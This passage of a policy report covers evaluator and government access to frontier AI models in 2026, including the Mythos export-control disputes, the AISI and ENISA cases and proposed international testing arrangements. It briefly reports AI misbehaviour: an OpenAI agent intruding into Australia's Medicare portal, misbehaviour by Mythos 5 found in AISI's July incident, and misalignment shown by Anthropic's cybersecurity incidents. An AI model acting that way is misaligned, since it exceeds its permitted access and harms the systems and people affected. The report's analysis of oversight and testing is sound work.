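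On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks they may fulfil it, since the accord's terms are less demanding than Altman's promise.

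A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. OpenAI's case suggests that a company can also weaken a promise without formally breaking it, by measuring itself against whichever of its promises is easiest to meet.

California law can make such a promise enforceable. Large developers have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote a commitment to embedded evaluators into its framework, ignoring it would break the law. The company could still remove the commitment later, but it would have to publish the change and justify it. Governments and customers could therefore check whether a promise appears in the framework to judge how serious it is.

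### One release in four markets

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer has signed the Code and the White House accord, and wants customers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. Including China is hypothetical, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China.

Before release, American agencies can ask for up to 30 days of access to the model, and AISI can ask for the same versions it has tested before. The developer may refuse either request. Under the Code, the developer must find independent evaluators for the EU's list of systemic risks, unless an exception applies. To launch in China, the developer must pass the security assessment and register. Once the model is on sale in Europe, the AI Office can demand access at any time on any of the grounds in Article 92. The auditor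 under the accord would examine the company's controls, as would an auditor under Illinois law from 2028.

These tests could delay the release. The American order lets the government start before "other trusted partners", but it is unclear whether evaluators count as partners. If they do, the Code's evaluators might have to wait 30 days before starting their 20 business days, or four weeks, of testing, for a total of 58 days. If the government and the evaluators worked at the same time, the tests would take about 30 days. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to shorten whichever tests carry the weakest sanction, or to use one of the Code's exceptions. The American framework should therefore let independent evaluators start at the same time as the government.

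A single thorough test of hacking ability might serve the Code, inform the accord's auditor and answer some of AISI's questions. But working for the developer makes an evaluator harder for the Commission to appoint, because the Commission must take into account contracts from the previous 12 months. It could still appoint METR or Apollo Research, which both have agreements with frontier developers, but a developer would have grounds to object. If companies embed most of the qualified evaluators, the AI Office may have few independent ones left. It could reduce this problem by putting specialists on its standing list early and paying them enough to turn down work from developers.

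The rules on confidentiality also conflict. If the AI Office has the developer switch off its logs, the developer may not notice when someone steals an official's login, and the stolen account could expose the weights. The Commission could keep its own logs, or have an independent security firm keep them, and share only what is needed to investigate a suspected breach. The American tests use classified NSA benchmarks, so the developer might learn from them that its model is dangerous but be unable to tell the AI Office why. It could still repeat the finding with unclassified tests, but that would take longer.

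An American export restriction would cause the most serious conflict. If the AI Office demanded the weights while American law forbade the developer to share them with foreigners, the developer could not obey both. Article 92 has no exception for a company whose government forbids access. The developer would have to get an American licence, leave the EU market or risk a fine, although the Commission could decide that a fine would be disproportionate.

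Remote access to a computer in the United States would avoid sending the weights abroad. But it would not satisfy a restriction based on nationality, such as June's, which according to Anthropic covered foreigners even inside the United States. The Commission might instead appoint American experts, who could examine the model lawfully. But they would still have to report to European officials, and American export law can also restrict sharing technical information.

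## When governments control who may test: the disputes of 2026

In 2026 the US government twice kept American models from foreign testers, in June with an export-control order and in September with a request to developers. As far as outsiders can tell, each restriction lasted less than three weeks and ended because the government changed its mind.

### From April to June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

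EU bodies had no access. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the EU had been asking for access since April, while Anthropic pointed to the danger of misuse. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called on the European Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, and by early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access.

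On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export-control directive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes its central demand, that Anthropic suspend access to two models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Lutnick's stated concern was technology essential to national security, and the government and the company also disagreed about a jailbreak. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, because it would have been difficult to comply with a rule based on nationality.

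Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 went on sale worldwide the next day. The EU had received an offer of Mythos and lost it within days. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

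### What ENISA and Anthropic had to settle

Anthropic's offer left most of the terms open. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source as saying that the two sides still needed a framework to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. Anthropic had an interest in this because a stolen ENISA login would give the thief a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The two sides would have had to agree on who could use the model, which machines they could use, and what ENISA could do with the results.

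The other question was how far Anthropic's own access would extend into EU systems, according to Financial Times reporting that heise online cites. Mythos is a closed model, so an agency that wants it to examine software has to send it the code or connect it to the system. The flaws it finds then pass through computers the agency doesn't control. If Anthropic keeps logs to catch misuse, it could end up holding a list of weaknesses in European public systems, which thieves or a foreign government might want. Evaluators have a similar problem keeping their test questions secret, but ENISA has to protect the security of its own side's systems. A workable agreement would limit what the company may store, how long it may keep it, and which staff may read it.

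ENISA eventually received access for defensive use only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It joined Project Glasswing, which by then had about 200 member organisations, including NATO. The Commission nevertheless said that ENISA was "testing the model". ENISA got access by agreement, and the AI Act gives the power to demand access to the Commission, not to ENISA, so The Next Web went too far in presenting this as an early example of the Act at work. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to share models with the AI Office because it is a regulator, which may be why a cybersecurity agency got access first. If the agreement limits ENISA to defensive use, the agency may not be free to tell the AI Office what it learns about the model.

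On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Access to Mythos came five months after Anthropic's first announcement, while access to GPT-6 Astra came about a week after its release. The June directive was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation, so it explains only part of the delay. After the directive ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, and the talks over terms continued. OpenAI had already shared an earlier model with the Commission that year, so it may have had terms to reuse.

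### September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times first reported this, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations did receive the model. Anthropic gave no public explanation, but its announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add others. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

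On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the request as covering these releases, which would make Opus 5.5 the second Anthropic model in a month that AISI missed.

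A senior American official told Politico that the request reflected "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos Preview in April and of GPT-6 Astra in the same fortnight that it missed Mythos 5.1. The official's claim could still be true if American agencies had finished with those models before AISI started, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether they had.

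The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is therefore the time between two newspaper reports. AISI probably lost early access to Anthropic's models for longer, since Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reported reversal.

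AISI has tested at least one new model before release since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In December, AISI also said that its recent findings came from pre-deployment testing. It has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but the summary of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not state whether this happened before release. Early access has resumed in practice, although no public document entitles AISI to it.

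### The case for home-country control

American officials have explained their position only in fragments, but it rests on a coherent argument. The argument is that frontier models are strategic assets, that sharing them early adds risk, and that American testers can do the work. If all of this is true, a foreign institute can reasonably wait until the United States has finished testing.

#### Models as strategic assets

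The claim that these models are strategic is easy to defend. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, expected more decisions like the one on Mythos 5.1. He argues that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

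A country can guard an asset, however, and still let allied testers examine it, because an evaluator who works through the developer's servers doesn't take away a copy. From 1 July anyone with an account could use Fable 5, so the remaining restrictions on Mythos 5 protected the version with weaker safeguards, not the underlying model. That version needs more protection, but American partners in Glasswing were already using it.

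Restrictions on closed models also leave users other ways to get capable models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the American review doesn't apply to open models, and RUSI notes that some of these are approaching frontier systems on cyber tests. RUSI also warns that cutting off allies encourages them to develop their own models or use Chinese ones. In June a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such projects take years and may fail, but if customers leave, the asset that the restrictions were meant to protect would lose value.

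#### The risk of sharing early

The official who spoke to Politico said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding flaws will find them in American hospitals and power stations too, and each additional user could misuse it or lose control of it. A foreign government might also use the model for espionage, which is a realistic worry if the NSA is already using Mythos that way.

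AISI's record partly supports the argument. When Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations because of its July incident. A cautious developer could have cited the incident as a reason to wait, but OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. The official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason, that these were "American companies".

The other incidents of 2026 suggest that a tester's nationality is a poor predictor of risk, since the failures at OpenAI, Irregular and Anthropic's contractor involved no foreign government. Washington could have asked AISI to prove that its tests were isolated and monitored. That would have addressed the danger more directly than making AISI wait.

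Even a short wait matters, too, because a new version can replace a model quickly. Mythos 5.2 came out only 69 days after Mythos 5.1. If AISI had to wait 30 days after a release, the length of the government's own early-access period, it would lose more than 40% of the time it had to test a model before the next version came out. A short head start for American defenders is reasonable, particularly if the model has found flaws that they need time to fix. But the request as Politico reported it had no time limit, so a slow American review could have kept AISI out until long after release.

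#### Whether American testers suffice

The United States has more testing capacity than any single institute's budget would indicate, so an American official could fairly ask what a British team would add. CAISI has agreements with five American developers, the NSA can test models against classified threats, and non-profits such as METR do some of the deepest work on whether models behave as intended.

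Miles Brundage of AVERI called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The two institutes' budgets support his comparison, but it leaves out the NSA, whose capacity for testing models is secret.

That secrecy makes the argument less convincing to foreign governments. Even if American testers find everything important, another country benefits only if they share what they find. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. A British minister cannot check whether American testing is enough to protect Britain, even if it is enough to protect the United States.

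### The affected countries' case

Other governments argue that the harms cross borders, that their own systems are exposed, and that separate testers find different faults. The events of 2026 somewhat support each claim, but the three claims justify different kinds of access.

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal shows that an American model can cause trouble in a country that had no part in developing it. Chatham House adds that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes would not prepare the United States for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash set off by AI, and would weaken the evidence that all sides would need. Cross-border harm gives other countries a strong claim to warnings and test results, but a weaker claim to access to the model itself, because a government can act on a warning without running the test itself.

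A better argument for access is that other countries have their own systems to protect. A national tax system or a regional hospital network may run software that no American partner in Glasswing has any reason to examine, although much of the world's software is shared and Europeans benefit when a partner fixes a browser. BNP Paribas, a French bank, expanded its work with the AI company Mistral to prepare for powerful cyber models while the EU was still waiting for Mythos. The NSA's head start makes this worse from a foreign government's point of view, because for up to 30 days an intelligence agency can have a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software while most other countries can't look for the same flaws.

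Britain has used its own tests to warn its own organisations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved an AISI exercise in all 12 runs. The exercise simulated a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC then told organisations to reassess their resilience. It could have given the same advice after an American test only if the Americans had shared the result promptly and in enough detail for British experts to trust it.

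There is good but limited evidence that separate testers find different faults. Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release audits had not alerted it to misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents revealed. AISI's July incident exposed other misbehaviour by Mythos 5, because the institute was running a different test under different conditions. However, Mythos 5 was already in use by then, so although the incident shows the value of a second tester, it does not show the value of testing before release. Some faults are also found only in a developer's own records, as Anthropic's four incidents were. Comparing what AISI and CAISI found in the same model would be more informative, but CAISI would have to publish its results.

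Early access matters most for faults that a developer can fix only before release, or that defenders need time to prepare for. Affected countries therefore have a reasonable claim to test the most dangerous models early, and a weaker one for routine upgrades. Their claim would also be easier to accept if their institutes could keep secrets and contain a model, which many cannot yet do.

In the public debate, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. If access depends on goodwill, a government can withhold it over an unrelated dispute, and Washington already treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. But a British law would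 not have resolved the June conflict, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the American directive.

### What blocked access

The disputes involved several obstacles, and removing one would often have left another in place.

| Obstacle | Example from 2026 | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | The directive of 12 June | The US Commerce Department |
| Nationality rules | The directive's ban on foreigners inside the United States | The Commerce Department, for instance by exempting named evaluators |
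| Secrecy | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework | The White House and the NSA |
| Developers' discretion | Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without AISI | The developer, if its government leaves it free to choose |
| The receiving agency's capacity | AISI's pause and ENISA's unfinished testing platform | The agency and the government that funds it |

An ordinary export control would stop a company from sending a model abroad, but a foreign evaluator might still be able to test it by travelling to the developer's office. The June directive prevented this because it restricted access according to who the user was. It would also have applied to any foreign employee of an American evaluator such as METR. A future directive could exempt evaluators whom both governments had already screened.

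Because of secrecy, a foreign institute cannot tell what it would have to do to qualify. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's power to demand models, which rests on a published law. Some secrecy is justified, because an adversary could learn from a detailed threshold which abilities worry the NSA most. The American government could still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how an ally can object. Britain learned at least some of what it knew in September from newspapers, or had to confirm it through them, which is a poor way for allies to manage a security risk.

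It is unclear how much discretion developers have. In August, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which partners could use the most restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic may have left AISI out because officials told it to, because it expected them to object, or for reasons of its own. RUSI points out that a company the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse, and that being close to the government can win contracts. A published standard for allied access would give developers something to cite when officials press them informally.

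Even an agency that has access to a model may not learn much from it. ENISA is small, and The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules with a team of 36. The Commission and ENISA are planning structured access that includes a secure testing platform, but the platform was not due until the end of 2026, months after ENISA received its first models. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is using, so it is unclear whether ENISA's results will apply to the version that others have. ENISA spent the summer negotiating for Mythos 5, and by the time its testers could start, Anthropic had replaced that model with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA doesn't have.

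## Proposed international arrangements, tested on the cases of 2026

Britain got AISI's early access back by lobbying. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, worked behind the scenes until the Trump administration changed its mind. Few governments have as much influence in Washington, and even Britain had no agreed procedure to use. The proposed international arrangements range from common terms and testing methods to letting governments halt the development of a model.

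| Design | Members | Legal force | Who grants access | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI's three pillars | Developers, evaluators and policymakers who choose to take part | None | The developer, by contract | Whoever the contract allows |
| NAAIMES guidance | Nine countries and the EU | None | Outside its scope | Evaluators decide what to report |
| EU blueprint and testing platform | EU bodies, national authorities, companies and researchers | Guidance, with no new duties for developers | The developer, using common criteria | Participants; ENISA combines the outcomes |
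| US–EU mutual recognition | The United States and the EU | Binding once both sides agree it | Nobody; it concerns test results for products | Authorities that accept the results |
| International consortium | Developers and independent evaluators | Whatever members accept on joining | Developers, with the consortium delegating the work | Depends on the terms of membership |
| Conditional treaty | States, including the United States and China | Binding | Governments, by requiring audits | Public institutes |

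### Shared standards without new powers

In a paper for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues propose a governance framework with three pillars: common language, secure access and feedback. For common language, developers, evaluators and policymakers would adopt one set of access levels, such as AL1 to AL3, and agree which evaluations need which level. For secure access, they would turn the paper's list of controls into shared practices for granting, monitoring and revoking access. An evaluator would ask only for what its test requires, and the developer would build an environment that let little else out. For feedback, the three groups would collect data on which threats occur and which controls work, then revise the risk ratings.

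Existing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum could do much of this without waiting for new laws. Hurel and colleagues warn that the EU's Code, British frameworks and other commitments may otherwise define adequate access differently, leaving an evaluator who works in several countries with contradictory requirements. Common terms would save such an evaluator a lot of negotiation. They would help less in a dispute like September's, when everyone understood what AISI wanted but the White House did not want AISI to have it yet.

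NAAIMES is the closest thing to a permanent international body for testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

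The network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. An evaluator first defines what it wants to measure, chooses benchmarks that measure it, and divides the questions into three sets. It uses perhaps two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator must not look at the final set while adjusting the prompts, or it may tailor them to those questions and overstate the model's ability.

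The evaluator should also keep full logs and record the exact model version, the company that ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. If institutes in two countries get different scores for the same model, they need these records to tell whether one of them used better prompts or received a degraded version. The guidance warns that commercial providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, and advises evaluators to investigate large differences from the developer's published scores.

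The guidance does not cover most of the tests at issue in 2026. It excludes attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents (such as AISI's 32-step network attack), studies of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. Automated tests are a sensible place for new evaluators to start, but those evaluators may never need a disputed frontier model. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

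NAAIMES held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. These exercises let institutes compare methods, but testing a public model doesn't require anyone's permission. The main precedents for joint testing of closed models are bilateral. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) treats these tests as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share information across borders.

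Those tests relied on each institute's own agreements with the companies. NAAIMES cannot make a developer admit a member's testers, and it cannot stop one member's government from keeping out testers from another member. The United States was a member and Britain was the coordinator when the White House made its request in September.

On 22 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI will help develop the technical practices. Butcher adds that Burnham pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. The G20 would bring in China, India and Brazil, which are not in NAAIMES. It also includes the United States, whose president thinks American developers should largely police themselves. "Appropriate transparency"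 could come to include evaluator access, but Burnham's commitment doesn't guarantee it.

### The EU's plan for access

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 7 July, a week after the United States withdrew its export-control directive. It has separate measures for organisations that want to use models for defence and organisations that evaluate them.

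The Commission and ENISA planned to write a blueprint for giving defenders structured access by the end of 2026. It would set criteria for which European organisations should receive models with advanced cyber abilities, from public authorities to power companies and researchers. The Commission complains that developers' existing criteria often lack transparency. The blueprint would also include security requirements and a common route for granting access, through which developers could tell Europeans early about planned programmes. It would be guidance, so developers could ignore it.

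The blueprint should also set out what EU bodies will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The action plan doesn't specify these measures, but it encourages organisations to use open models for defence and says the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states.

The testing platform is another measure for defenders. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, would run a secure environment where a hospital or a power company could test how well a model finds and fixes flaws. Participants would bring their own access keys and tools, pay their own costs, and follow shared rules on security and confidentiality. Because the platform would not supply a model, a hospital that Anthropic had refused access would gain little from it.

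The Commission plans to support a new European evaluation capacity in 2027. It must cover cybersecurity and would also look at areas such as biotechnology. The Commission notes that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. The new capacity would assess dangerous abilities and safeguards, produce early warnings and give developers a European option when the Code calls for an outside evaluator. It would not certify models. The Commission will also propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code.

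The evaluation capacity would do more for evaluator access than the blueprint or the platform, because it would support the AI Office, which already has the legal power to demand access to a model but has few staff to test one.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, American authorities would accept a European laboratory's tests of a router against American security requirements, and the manufacturer would not have to pay for the same tests twice. In a trade framework of August 2025, the United States and the EU committed to negotiating such an agreement for cybersecurity. DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), an industry association's proposal, recommends starting with product assurance, where each side would accept results from the other's competent testing bodies. In May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was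 still urging the two sides to start work.

The EU and Canada are at an even earlier stage. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) records their intention to begin exploratory talks on recognising each other's assessments of cybersecurity products and products that use AI.

Neither plan covers dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models, and extending them to do so would be hard. A product assessment checks whether something meets fixed requirements, and none exist for, say, how much a model may know about network attacks. Scholefield and colleagues also quote AISI's 2024 warning that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

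Recognition could widen or narrow evaluators' access, depending on whether governments recognised each other's evaluators or each other's results. If the United States recognised AISI as a qualified evaluator, AISI would have a stronger claim to test American models. If Britain agreed to accept CAISI's results, the United States could say that AISI no longer needed to test those models itself.

Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognise each other's results. They cite work by Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models from its own country. This is realistic, but it would leave Britain and the EU relying on American testers, which both objected to in 2026.

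The German Marshall Fund suggests building on the cybersecurity agreement to create a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments could settle disputes over export controls. At a G7 summit in France around the time of the June directive, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a larger arrangement, a US-led coalition with binding rules, including rules on structured access to advanced models. Such a coalition could give allies more reliable access than they had in 2026, but the US government would probably still have the largest say in who got it.

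### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed an organisation that AI developers and independent evaluators would join. They knew of few outside evaluators of large-scale risks at the time, and listed six. They worried that evaluators lacked diversity and independence, that evaluators' effort was not directed where it was most useful, and that competition could lower standards.

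The consortium would set priorities, delegate evaluations and develop standards. It would also simplify communication. For example, five developers, ten evaluators and ten regulators would need 200 relationships for each organization to deal directly with every organization in the other two groups, but only 25 if each dealt with the consortium instead.

Developers have organised in the Frontier Model Forum, and evaluators in the separate AI Evaluator Forum. A consortium could bring them together to negotiate standard access terms, which neither group can impose on the other. Its main weakness is that developers would help run the body that organises tests of their own models. To reduce this conflict of interest, developers could fund the consortium and supply the models without having a vote on who tests them or what the evaluators publish.

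### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and recommended a treaty of their own. It would let companies develop powerful models on condition that public institutes find the risks acceptable:

1. The treaty sets a threshold for the computation used to train a model. National institutes decide the figure, revise it and may add other measures.
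2. Public bodies evaluate each model above the threshold, with grey-box or white-box access. They do this during development, at intervals the institutes approve.
3. Other auditors, who could be accredited private firms, check the developer's security and management of risk.
4. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty make sure that development pauses.
5. Governments check compliance by tracking AI chips, requiring cloud companies to report how much computing their customers use, and inspecting sites.

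The threshold would determine how many developers the treaty covered. Earlier proposals would start oversight anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. A low threshold could cover university projects, while a high one could miss a dangerous but efficiently trained model. Letting the institutes change the figure without renegotiating the treaty is therefore sensible.

The treaty would need both the United States and China, and ideally would cover military models too. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported, and in November their leaders discussed guardrails. The reported outcomes do not include testing each other's models or exchanging test results. The closest the talks seem to come to evaluation is the incident channel, which might be used to warn of a dangerous capability.

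### What an agreement could contain

Parts of these designs could go into an agreement on evaluator access, though none is a complete agreement on its own. The terms below marked "inferred" fill gaps that the disputes and incidents of 2026 exposed, and their deadlines are examples.

| Provision | Possible term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Access tiers | Developers provide AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for step changes. | Charnock and colleagues proposed the levels, and Hurel and colleagues suggest adopting them or something similar. Making them a duty is inferred. |
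| Triggers | Testing is due when a model passes a computing threshold, or when the developer's own tests find a serious new capability. | Scholefield and colleagues propose the threshold. The use of developers' tests is inferred. |
| Notice period | Developers give 30 business days' notice of a release: 20 for testing and 10 for acting on the results. | The 20 days come from the EU's Code. The rest is inferred. |
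| Evaluator recognition | Members accept each other's accredited evaluators unless they object in writing for a specific reason. | Inferred from agreements on product testing. |
| Security baseline | Evaluators pass a security assessment, use accounts that expire, and monitor risky tests live. | Hurel and colleagues propose the assessment and expiry. Live monitoring is inferred from AISI's changes after its July incident. |
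| Sharing of results | Evaluators report a dangerous capability to the developer within 24 hours. Members receive the conclusion at the same time, and only agencies that need the method receive it. | Hurel and colleagues propose a deadline in hours for telling the developer. The rest is inferred. |
| Emergency suspension | Governments pause a model if the institutes find unacceptable risk. A government may suspend a foreign evaluator for at most 10 days. | Scholefield and colleagues propose the pause. The limit on suspending evaluators is inferred. |
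| Dispute settlement | A standing panel rules within 10 days. Meanwhile the evaluator may continue in a secure enclave in the developer's country. | Inferred. The German Marshall Fund proposes a forum for disputes but no panel or deadline. |

### Case one: a home government delays a foreign tester

RUSI's framework would have changed nothing for AISI in September, because it covers companies and independent researchers, not government institutes. NAAIMES could have given Britain a place to raise its complaint. The delay would have harmed Britain less if CAISI had run the same tests as AISI and shared its logs, but the network's guidance doesn't require anyone to share results with another government.

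The EU's plan would have done more for ENISA, which waited three months for Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). With a blueprint in place, Anthropic and ENISA could have started from agreed security rules instead of negotiating their own. The contingency plan might also have given European defenders another model to use in the meantime. Neither measure would have overridden the American directive, and the EU's plan does not cover Britain.

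Mutual recognition of evaluators would have put more pressure on Washington, which would have had to explain why an institute it had already approved could not test a model. But trade agreements usually let governments make exceptions for national security, and the White House could have relied on one. An agreement that did not limit this exception would fail in the most important cases, when a government cites national security to block testing.

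A consortium would have helped more in September than in June. The September restriction was a request, and developers might have found it easier to refuse if they had already promised equal access to every accredited evaluator. The June directive was a legal order, which a company must obey even if doing so breaks a promise to a consortium.

Even the conditional treaty might not have given AISI the early access Britain wanted. If each institute did the deepest testing only on its own country's models, CAISI would have examined Mythos 5.1, and AISI would have received the results and relied on CAISI's conclusions.

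The 10-day limit on suspending an evaluator would have made the clearest difference, ending the 17-day restriction a week sooner. It could also have shortened the delay for Mythos 5.1 by about a month, since that model had been out for 40 days when the reversal became public. This estimate assumes that the government was responsible for the whole delay. The panel would also have to work quickly, because Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 within three months.

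### Case two: a dangerous capability just before release

Suppose that three days before a planned release, an evaluator finds that a model can break into well-defended company networks by itself. The developer believes its safeguards are good enough and wants to release on time.

Under RUSI's proposed controls, the evaluator would have to report the finding to the developer within an agreed number of hours. The people who can fix the safeguards would then know about it, but the developer would still decide whether to release. NAAIMES's guidance could make the finding harder to dismiss, since an evaluator with good logs and a separate set of final tests can show that it didn't keep tuning the evaluation until it got an alarming result. Another institute could also repeat the work more easily. However, the current guidance only partly covers this sort of test, because the model is acting as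 an agent.

The EU could act under laws it already has. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators along with their own report on the model. The Commission can then require more safeguards or restrict the model in the EU. With the new evaluation capacity, the Commission could learn of risks earlier. The developer could still release the model elsewhere, and someone outside Europe could use it against a European network.

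Mutual recognition would save other governments from repeating the test. Mutual recognition agreements for products mainly let a pass in one country count in another, but with frontier models, governments have more reason to accept each other's failing results, because a dangerous ability is easier to prove than to rule out. They could act on another country's finding of danger and still do their own tests before relying on a finding of safety.

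The test must also resemble the harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model may answer biology questions well yet be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers to step in. A break-in on a realistic, monitored network comes close to that standard, unlike a high score on security questions.

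A consortium could reduce the developer's fear of falling behind competitors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted it to help coordinate responses to evaluation results. Members could agree in advance that after a finding like this one, they would all check their own models and hold back any with the same ability. Competition law might forbid rivals from delaying products together, so governments would probably have to approve the arrangement.

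The treaty is the only one of these designs that could stop the release everywhere. But the institutes would first have to agree that the risk was unacceptable, and the recommendations include no rule for disagreements. Three days is also very little time to persuade several governments. The treaty's evaluations during development may therefore be more useful than its power to pause, because they would often find the ability months before anyone announced a release date.

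### Speed, secrecy, membership and enforcement
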